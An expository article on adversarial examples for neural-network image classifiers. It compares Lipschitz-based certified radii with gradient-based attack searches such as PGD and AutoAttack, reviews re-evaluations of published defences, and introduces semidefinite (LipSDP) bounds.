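# Lipschitz and Input-Output Stability Certificates for Neural Networks, Compared with Adversarial-Example Search

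## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and certified distances

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training fits the network's internal numbers, called weights, to labelled examples. A well-trained network classifies most new images correctly, but many such networks make mistakes when someone deliberately makes a very small change to an image. An adversarial example is an input altered by a small perturbation chosen so that the network's prediction changes.

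There are two ways to assess how vulnerable a network is to adversarial perturbations. One is to search for a perturbation that works. The other is to compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the network can amplify any change to its input, and use that bound to derive a distance within which no perturbation can alter the prediction. This distance is a certificate, a computed quantity that proves a property for every input in a stated set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the idea of the Lipschitz constant to an 1864 study of Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

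### The discovery of adversarial examples

Two groups described the problem independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online version 2017), approached it from computer security, where spammers and malware writers have a reason to mislead classifiers. They considered a detector that computes a score g(x) and flags x as malicious when g(x) ≥ 0. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the x with the lowest score within a set distance of x⁰.

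Their realistic test case was a detector of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts as its inputs. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to corrupt the file, so they let the attacker only add keywords and measured distance as the number added. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, when it was tuned to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files.

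Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of image classifiers. For a given image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output a different label they had chosen. They report finding one for every network and image they tried, and that the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy on its own training images to zero, although its test error was only 1.64%. With random noise about seventeen times as strong, the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly, though a person could hardly read them. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and testing with random noise is a poor guide to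 the worst case.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, which counts against the explanation, accepted by many readers, that the depth of the networks is to blame. The 2013 results support this point. The PDF detector above was linear, and in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues a linear digit classifier failed at a distortion of 0.062, barely more than the distortion at which the network failed. Research on adversarial examples continues, with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) a recent example.

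### Gain and the Lipschitz constant

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a tiny change in the input could cause a large change in the output. Their answer, which requires a few definitions, is the starting point for work on certificates.

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Layer k multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W_k, adds a bias vector b_k, and applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry of the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function, and its outputs are the class scores.

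Measuring sizes and distances requires a norm. The l2 norm of a vector v is its Euclidean length, ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_n²), and the l2 distance between two images is the l2 norm of their difference.

There are now two ways to say how much a function f amplifies. Engineers often use the gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size, ‖f(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, measured from a fixed reference such as zero. The Lipschitz constant compares pairs of inputs instead. It is the smallest number L for which

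‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

For robustness only the Lipschitz constant will do, and a small example shows why. Take

f(x) = 10 [ReLU(x − 9.9) − ReLU(x − 10)].

This function is zero up to x = 9.9, rises to 1 at x = 10, and stays at 1 after that. Its gain is 0.1, the largest value of |f(x)| / |x|, which occurs at x = 10. The function is less safe than this small gain suggests, because its slope between 9.9 and 10 is 10. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 10, a hundred times the gain.

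Now suppose a classifier labels an input "high" when f(x) is above ½ and "low" otherwise. At x = 10 the output is 1, which is ½ above the threshold. The label changes at x = 9.95, a move of 0.05, which is the distance given by dividing ½ by the Lipschitz constant. Dividing ½ by the gain of 0.1 instead would wrongly suggest that the input can move by 5 without changing the label. A gain measured from zero limits how large the output can be, but not how quickly it can change between two inputs that are both far from zero. Adversarial examples depend on that rate of change because they involve two neighbouring inputs.

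Control engineers call the Lipschitz constant the incremental gain because it applies to increments, meaning the differences between two inputs and between their outputs. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) uses the two names interchangeably for systems that turn one sequence in time into another. The bound γ means that, when two runs start from identical initial conditions, the summed squared difference of the outputs never exceeds γ² times that of the inputs. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same measure and notes that it is equivalent to a Lipschitz constant of γ. The term is still used, for instance in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses a network's Lipschitz bound in a stability condition for a whole feedback loop. *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl*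 (2023), which presents a software package for such models, describes the bound more simply as a measure of how smooth the network is.

### The product bound

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. For a function with many inputs and a single output, it is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the domain, provided the domain is convex (has no gaps or dents) (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A certificate needs an upper bound on this norm, but measuring the gradient at one image, or even a million, gives only a lower bound. The step function above, for example, has slope zero at x = 9.8 and slope 10 a little further on. For this reason, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) warn in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the gradient at the data point gives a false sense of security.

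Szegedy and colleagues obtained one layer by layer. Compare two inputs to a layer. The bias is the same for both and cancels in the difference. The weight matrix W_k stretches the difference by at most its largest singular value, written ‖W_k‖, which is the stretching factor in the direction that the matrix stretches most. The ReLU never pushes two numbers further apart, since |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| ≤ |a − b|. So the Lipschitz constant of the layer is at most ‖W_k‖. Chaining the layers multiplies the factors, and for a network of K layers

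L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

This is the product bound. It takes little computation and is always valid for networks of this kind, but it can be enormous. For the image classifier AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues list upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers (layers that slide one small set of weights across the image) and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers that follow. The product of these bounds is roughly 790,000, not counting the network's normalisation layers.

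How much of such a number is real amplification, and how much comes from the method of bounding? A network small enough to work through by hand gives a first idea. Call it the ramp network:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The function is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. Its steepest slope is 1, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The network that computes it has two hidden units. The first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and 1, and the second is a row with entries 1 and −1. Each matrix has a largest singular value of √2, so the product bound is √2 · √2 = 2, twice the true constant.

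The excess arises because the product bound multiplies the worst case of one layer by the worst case of the next, whether or not a single input change can cause both. In the ramp network, the second layer stretches by its full √2 only when the two hidden units move by equal amounts in opposite directions, which never happens. For x between 0 and 1, only the first unit moves. Above 1, both move by the same amount in the same direction, and their contributions cancel. Methods based on a matrix inequality can avoid some of this excess by treating all the layers together.

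Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the sum of two functions with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂ has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, and that stacking their outputs into one longer vector gives at most √(L₁² + L₂²). A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus that of those layers. For activation functions, Luo and colleagues give a constant of 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They also correct the constant for the sigmoid function from 1, the figure in earlier work, to ¼. If an activation function's constant exceeds 1, the product must include that constant for every layer where the function appears.

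Dot-product self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, and its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Luo and colleagues review bounds that hold within a limited region of inputs, and these bounds increase with sequence length. Modified forms of attention behave better, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. Most of the theory of Lipschitz certificates is about older and simpler architectures, and its results do not automatically carry over to language models.

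### From a margin to a certified radius

A Lipschitz constant alone does not settle whether a prediction can change. That also depends on how far ahead the winning class is. Write F(x) for the vector of scores and c for the predicted class. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x) = F_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of F_j(x).

Let a perturbation δ change the scores by Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x). By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. A rival class j can overtake c only if its score gains at least M(x) on the score of c, which means Δ_j − Δ_c ≥ M(x). The remaining step is to find how large Δ_j − Δ_c can be when ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

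Say the permitted length is 1. If the perturbation spends all of it on lowering the predicted class, the gap closes by 1. If it lowers the predicted class by 1/√2 and raises the rival by 1/√2, the length is still 1, since ½ + ½ = 1, but the gap closes by 2/√2 = √2, or about 1.41. No other split does better. In general the gap closes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change as long as

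‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, a distance within which the prediction is proved not to change. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the formula in this form. An upper bound on L can replace L, because a larger value only makes the radius smaller. Calculating the radius takes little computation, because the bound is computed once per network and the margin comes from the ordinary evaluation of the input.

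The factor √2 is specific to the l2 norm. For the general lp norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the entries' absolute values), Luo and colleagues derive the factor 2^(1−1/p), with L measured in the same norm at input and output. The factor is 2 in the l∞ norm (the largest absolute value), because both scores can move by the full amount at once, and 1 in the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values).

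Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper variant for networks whose last layer is a plain matrix. They take a Lipschitz bound, L_sub, for only the part of the network before that layer and multiply it by the length of the difference between the two matrix rows that produce the competing scores. They divide each rival's deficit by this product, and the smallest result is the radius. It is at least as large as the radius from the first formula with L = L_sub times the largest singular value of the last matrix. The gain is considerable when the two rows are nearly the same, as they may be for similar classes.

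When the sign of a single score F(x) decides between two classes, the prediction cannot change until the score reaches zero, so the certified radius is |F(x)| / L. The √2 is not needed because there is no second score that could rise as the first falls. Subtracting ½ from the ramp network's output turns it into such a classifier, with the boundary at x = 0.5 and the same Lipschitz constant. At x = 0.8 the score is 0.3, so the true constant of 1 certifies a radius of 0.3, which is the exact distance to the boundary, while the product bound of 2 certifies only 0.15. At x = 3 the score is 0.5, and even the true constant certifies only 0.5, although the boundary is 2.5 away. The formula assumes that the score falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, but here it is flat for most of that distance.

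Because the radius is a ratio, neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant means much alone. Multiplying the last layer by 100 makes both 100 times larger without making any prediction safer. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large bounds do not establish that adversarial examples exist, while small bounds guarantee that they cannot appear. The first claim is correct, but the second holds only for a given margin. With the product of 790,000 for AlexNet, an image with a margin of 10 (a figure picked for illustration) would get a certified radius of about 0.000009. Changing one pixel by one of the usual 256 brightness levels moves the image by 0.004, which is far outside that radius. The certificate is valid but too small to be useful, and it is not evidence that the network is fragile at that distance.

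### Stable predictions and correct ones

A certified radius proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. If a network confidently misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same wrong answer for every image within that radius. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation can change its output, yet it is useless. This is also a practical concern in training, where Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that constant functions become the optimal solution if the required radius is large enough.

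The proof also holds only for the distance measure it uses. In one experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network on 28-by-28-pixel images to have large certified radii, and the median radius was 1.02 in the l2 norm. If a perturbation changes all 784 pixels equally, this radius allows a change of only about 0.036 per pixel, since 1.02/√784 ≈ 0.036. The same radius allows a single pixel to change from black to white. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel doesn't change which digit a reader sees, but the l2 distance between the two images can be several times the radius, and then the certificate does not apply.

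The appropriate distance depends on the use. Biggio and colleagues wanted it to reflect the attacker's effort, so they counted added keywords for PDF files and suggested limiting the number of changed words for spam. For text, Luo and colleagues describe certificates in the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Work on images mostly uses the l2 norm, largely because singular values make it easy to compute with. A bound on the network cannot guarantee that every picture within a given l2 radius shows the same thing, because that depends on the pictures and how people see them.

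## What a search for adversarial examples establishes

Once someone has chosen a distance measure and a radius, the most direct test of a prediction is to search within that radius for an input that changes it. Even for tiny images, there are too many inputs to try them all, so attackers treat the search as an optimisation problem and follow the network's gradients. This takes little computation and often works. But a search that finds nothing does not show that no such input exists, because a poor search can miss one.

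### How gradient attacks work

Take an attacker who knows all the weights, which researchers call the white-box setting. The attacker picks a loss function ℓ(x′, y) that grows as the network does worse on the correct class y, and tries to solve

maximise ℓ(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted radius. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. It turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = e^(F_i) / Σ_j e^(F_j), and takes −log p_y, which is close to zero when the network is confident and correct.

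The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

1. Start at x, or at a random point within distance ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In the l2 norm this is the gradient divided by its length. In the l∞ norm it is the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by α.
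4. If the new point lies outside the permitted radius, replace it with the nearest point inside. In the l2 norm this means shrinking the perturbation to length ε, and in the l∞ norm it means clipping each pixel's change to ±ε.
5. Repeat from step 2, often for hundreds of rounds, and check whether the predicted class has changed.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single l∞ step of size ε.

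The ramp classifier from the previous section, with score f(x) − 0.5 and its boundary at x = 0.5, illustrates the steps. The attack starts at x = 0.8, where the score is 0.3 and the slope is 1, and lowers the score in steps of 0.1. With ε = 0.4, it moves through 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.4, where the score is −0.1 and the class has changed. With ε = 0.2, the projection stops it at 0.6, and it correctly finds no adversarial example, since the boundary is 0.3 away.

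PGD needs a radius in advance. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. In the version by Carlini and Wagner, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the attacker maximises

ℓ(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖.

Increasing λ keeps the attack closer to x but can prevent it from succeeding. A binary search over λ finds the closest successful adversarial example the method can produce. On the ramp at x = 0.8, such an attack would shrink the distance from 0.4 to just over 0.3.

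### What a success proves

Write d*(x) for the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. This is the quantity everyone would like to know. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance d_attack, then d* cannot be larger than that. A certified radius r works from the other side, since it rules out every input closer than r. Together they give

r ≤ d* ≤ d_attack.

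At x = 0.8 on the ramp, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.15 and the PGD run found an adversarial example at 0.4, so the true distance to the nearest one lies between those values. It is 0.3, so the certificate was 0.15 too low and the attack 0.1 too high. Without knowing the true distance, we couldn't tell how much of the gap came from each method. Comparing the two results also helps check the software, because if an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, at least one of the calculations is wrong.

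In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) set up the same comparison at a fixed radius ε. They consider the maximum value of a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score within ε of the input. Any attack gives a lower bound on this maximum, and a certification method gives an upper bound. An adversarial example exists if the lower bound is positive, and none exists if the upper bound is negative for every wrong class. When the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the two bounds don't establish whether an adversarial example exists, which is common for many networks of practical size.

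A pair of inputs also tells us something about the Lipschitz constant. By definition L is at least

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

for any two different inputs. On the ramp, the inputs 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.6/0.6 = 1, so with the product bound we know that 1 ≤ L ≤ 2. An adversarial example is such a pair, and it comes with a convenient formula. To overturn a margin of M(x), the scores must move by at least M(x)/√2 in the l2 norm, for the reason behind the certified radius formula. A success at l2 distance d therefore proves that

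L ≥ M(x) / (√2 · d).

For example, if an adversarial image at distance 0.5 overturns a margin of 10, L is at least 14. This lower bound can be weak, because the attack is designed to change the class rather than to find the steepest part of the function. No number of pairs of original and adversarial images gives an upper bound on L, and the same is true of gradients measured at single images.

### Why an attack can miss

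If the attack on the ramp starts at x = 5, where the score is 0.5 and the function is flat, the gradient is exactly zero. PGD therefore stays at 5, however many rounds it runs and however large ε is. The class changes at x = 0.5, a distance of 4.5, so an attack with ε = 5 should find an adversarial example. Instead it fails, and the result looks just like the failure at x = 0.8 with ε = 0.2, where no adversarial example exists.

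Random starting points help here. With ε = 5, the attack may start anywhere between 0 and 10. A start below 0.5 is already an adversarial example, and from a start between 0.5 and 1 the slope leads down to the boundary, so one start in ten succeeds. After 22 independent starts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. For an image with thousands of pixels, useful starting points can be far rarer. Comparing scores at widely separated inputs would also reveal the drop, without using gradients.

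Zero gradients can also arise where the function is not flat. Multiplying a network's last layer by 100 does not make its predictions more robust, but it can stop a gradient-based attack. A margin of 2 becomes 200, the rival class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of terms weighted by these probabilities, so it becomes exactly zero too. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a published image classifier whose gradients were zero in almost every entry. PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

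This can happen unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks, trained on voting data, that often assigned the maximum possible confidence to one of two classes. Rounding then made the gradients zero, which made the measured robustness falsely high. Using a different loss function removed the problem.

Croce and Hein's remedy was a suite of four attacks called AutoAttack, chosen so that the weaknesses of one would not sink the whole test:

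- PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy loss. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the method halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point found so far.
- The same method on a loss that divides the margin by a second difference between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
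- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, a minimum-norm method.
- Square Attack, a search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with a budget of 5,000 evaluations.

Croce and Hein ran their attack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, using the same settings throughout. They measured attacked accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack at a stated radius. In all but two cases it was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Most of those papers had therefore overstated their models' robustness, even against an attack that was not tuned to each model.

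AutoAttack has since become the usual test. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the public RobustBench leaderboard that were tested with it at just one common setting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports matching AutoAttack's estimates with a different design that uses a reformulated objective and no restarts. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and the next few cases show why it could only be a minimum.

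### Re-evaluations of published defences

A defence is a change to a network, its training or its input that is meant to remove adversarial examples or make them harder to find. For years, researchers published defences with impressive accuracy under attack, and other researchers then broke them. Raghunathan and colleagues mention one that was broken after five days.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two with provable guarantees. Seven of the nine owed their results to misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, staying within the perturbation limits each paper had set.

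Misleading gradients can be sorted by cause, and each cause has its own countermeasure. Some defences put a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values, in front of the classifier. The attacker can run the real step on the forward pass and treat it as leaving the image unchanged on the backward pass, which gives an inexact gradient that is often good enough. Other defences add randomness, so each gradient reflects only one random draw, and the attacker can fix this by averaging over many draws. In very long computations the gradient can vanish or explode, and a change of variables can avoid the part that causes this.

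One randomised defence resized and padded each image at random. The paper proposing it reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tested and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used an attack that averaged over the random transformations, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They had picked the defences to illustrate a range of ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general, but it does show that good intentions and peer review were not enough to ensure a reliable measurement of robustness.

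Tramèr and colleagues' clearest case is a defence that uses an activation function called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The loss then consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them, and a gradient computed on one plateau gives no information about the jumps. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack, accuracy fell to 0.16%. In another defence, the operation log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y, made the gradients numerically unstable.

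The pattern continued after standard attack suites became available. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a method that combines predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of an image. Under AutoAttack, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8/255, the defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They found that the rule for combining predictions spoiled the gradients, so they built attacks against a copy that used a plain average and applied the results to the real defence. When they also averaged over the randomness and used more steps, accuracy dropped to about 11%. The figures come from only 100 test images, but a 50-point drop is far larger than the sampling error.

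Reported attacks can also be wrong. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found a bug in the first version of that report. It allowed perturbations up to ten times too large, because each stage of the attack measured its limit from the previous stage's output. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. Such checks make a claimed success easier to verify than a claimed failure.

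Purification defences are a more recent example. They use an image-generating model to add noise to the input and then remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. An exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, so earlier tests used approximations. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) made exact gradients practical by recomputing the intermediate steps as needed instead of storing them. The original paper on one such defence, DiffPure, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack, while Du, Hill and Cai measured 42.75%. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since they took the higher figure from the original paper and did not rerun that attack.

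They also found that some evaluations overstate an attack's success. A randomised defence occasionally misclassifies an image by chance, so an attacker who stops at the first mistake and counts it as a success exaggerates the damage. Under an earlier attack, the same kind of defence had a reported accuracy of 46.88%. When Du and colleagues judged the attack's images by their average result over 50 purification runs, the accuracy was 61.57%.

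Accuracy under attack depends on the attack used, and even a slightly weaker attack makes the same network look safer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100 and omits one of AutoAttack's components. It acknowledges that its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than on the leaderboard as a result. This is harmless when comparing models under the same settings.

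### Adversarial training

One family of defences has mostly survived these re-evaluations. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for all the network's weights and biases, and the average runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training against the worst perturbation. If the solution brought the inner maximum close to zero for some image, no permitted perturbation of that image could fool the network.

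In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum for a large network. PGD supplies some perturbation δ̂ in its place, and

ℓ(θ, x + δ̂, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y).

Training lowers the left-hand side. Brau and colleagues point out that this is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss falls too. The left-hand side can fall because the network becomes harder to fool or because its gradients become less useful to the attack.

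Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, which spoils the gradients. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The attack used in training had been too weak to make the network resist stronger ones.

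Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD does better than this on ordinary networks. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher maxima than PGD, and that a network trained against PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks. They also conceded that their runs could have missed isolated, much higher maxima.

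The conjecture has held up fairly well in practice. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims for adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as the only empirical defence that does not end up broken. But the protection is partial. The original CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy under Mądry and colleagues' own strongest attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation and reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

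### When a failed search is useful evidence

Search is still useful despite this record, partly because it needs almost nothing from the network. Square Attack requires only the network's output scores, so an attacker can use it on architectures that have no finite Lipschitz constant, such as the standard attention layers of the previous section. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that gradient-free search alone is often enough to break a defence. A successful search also produces a concrete input that engineers can inspect, reproduce and add to the training data.

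Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 100-step attack on one image takes about as much computation as 100 ordinary training steps on that image. Some defences take far more computation to attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a two-day attack on a purification defence, run on two A100 graphics processors. It reduced accuracy to about 20%, compared with 69% after an earlier attempt by the same team that used less computation.

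The result of a search also depends on the searcher's skill. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and they tested whether language-model agents could break defences unaided. Their best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. That result dates from March 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. Another agent in the study broke 75% of simplified, textbook-style defences but only 13% of the real ones, so a search that works on simplified defences may still fail on messy real code.

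The more evidence there is that a search would have found an adversarial example if one existed, the more weight its failure deserves. The best way to get that evidence is to run the attack on a network known to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues used a test of this kind, in which the evaluator first retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation of the ensemble defence found these examples only 60% of the time. Running this test first would have shown that the defence's 62% accuracy could not be trusted.

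Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs that take less compute to check: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Success should also rise with the permitted radius and reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. These checks can expose a bad search, but passing them all does not establish that the search is good. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the habit of treating a clean result on all of them as proof that the gradients are sound. Other common advice, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises from earlier guidelines, is to adapt the attack to the defence,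 use several different kinds of attack and confirm that each has converged.

Repeated failures from random starts give an approximate upper limit on an attack's success rate. Suppose the attack finds an adversarial example from each random start with probability p. The chance that N independent starts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/N. So 100,000 failures are good evidence that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 would succeed with that attack. They don't rule out an adversarial example that this attack almost never reaches, and a different attack might find it on the first try.

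How much a failed search establishes depends on who or what will choose the inputs. Mądry and colleagues compare their approach to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power rather than every conceivable attacker. If the real attackers have the same methods as the testers and no more time, a thorough search that finds nothing is reasonable evidence that they will fail too. It is much weaker evidence about every input within the radius, or about attackers who will have better methods in a few years.

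## Bounding the gain with a matrix inequality

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant has to cover every pair of inputs, unlike a search. The product bound does this by assuming the worst case for each layer separately, so it gave 2 for the ramp network, whose true constant is 1.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) replaces the layer-by-layer argument with one calculation that uses all the weight matrices together. Its method, LipSDP, uses a linear matrix inequality, which requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on some unknown numbers to have no positive eigenvalues. This condition, written M ≼ 0, means that uᵀMu ≤ 0 for every vector u. Minimising a linear function under such a condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), which standard software can solve.

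### From a slope to a quadratic inequality

The method starts with a single hidden unit, which receives a number v and returns z = φ(v), where φ is the activation function. Feed the network two different inputs and write Δv and Δz for the resulting differences in v and z. The function φ is slope-restricted between α and β if

α ≤ Δz/Δv ≤ β whenever Δv ≠ 0.

In other words, the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between α and β. For the ReLU and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1. Fazlyab and colleagues use the same limits for the sigmoid, which is valid but loose. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives the tight upper limit of ¼.

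A ratio is awkward to combine with other conditions, so the next step removes the division. A number lies between α and β exactly when its distances above α and above β have opposite signs or one of them is zero. Multiplying by Δv² gives

(Δz − αΔv)(Δz − βΔv) ≤ 0,

which also holds when Δv = 0, since then Δz = 0 too. For the ReLU this becomes

Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality relating the difference between any two inputs of an activation function to the difference between the corresponding outputs. It can also be written with a matrix multiplied on both sides by the vector (Δv, Δz). *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) calls such a matrix an incremental multiplier matrix.

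The constraint contains more information than the fact used by the product bound, which is only that the ReLU never increases a distance, or Δz² ≤ Δv². To see how much more, expand the square in

2Δz(Δv − Δz) = Δv² − Δz² − (Δv − Δz)².

Because the activation never increases a distance, Δv² − Δz² is at least zero. The slope restriction raises this lower bound to (Δv − Δz)². It excludes functions such as the absolute value, which never increases a distance but can move its output in the opposite direction from its input, as when v moves from 0 to −1 and the output moves from 0 to 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes most of LipSDP's advantage over the product bound to the slope restriction.

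From here on, the calculation uses only the inequality, not the exact shape of the activation function. Anything proved for all pairs (Δv, Δz) that satisfy the inequality also holds for the real network. Control engineers have long used this approach for components that are hard to model exactly. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) cites examples going back to 1966.

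### The inequality for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ acts on each entry separately and has slopes between 0 and 1. For two inputs that differ by Δx, the biases cancel, and the differences inside the network are

Δv = W₁Δx and Δy = W₂Δz,

where Δv, Δz and Δy are now vectors. Each hidden unit i has its own constraint Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0. Multiply it by 2λ_i, where λ_i ≥ 0 is a weight called a multiplier, and add up the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T and zeros elsewhere, the sum is

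2Δzᵀ T (W₁Δx − Δz) ≥ 0.

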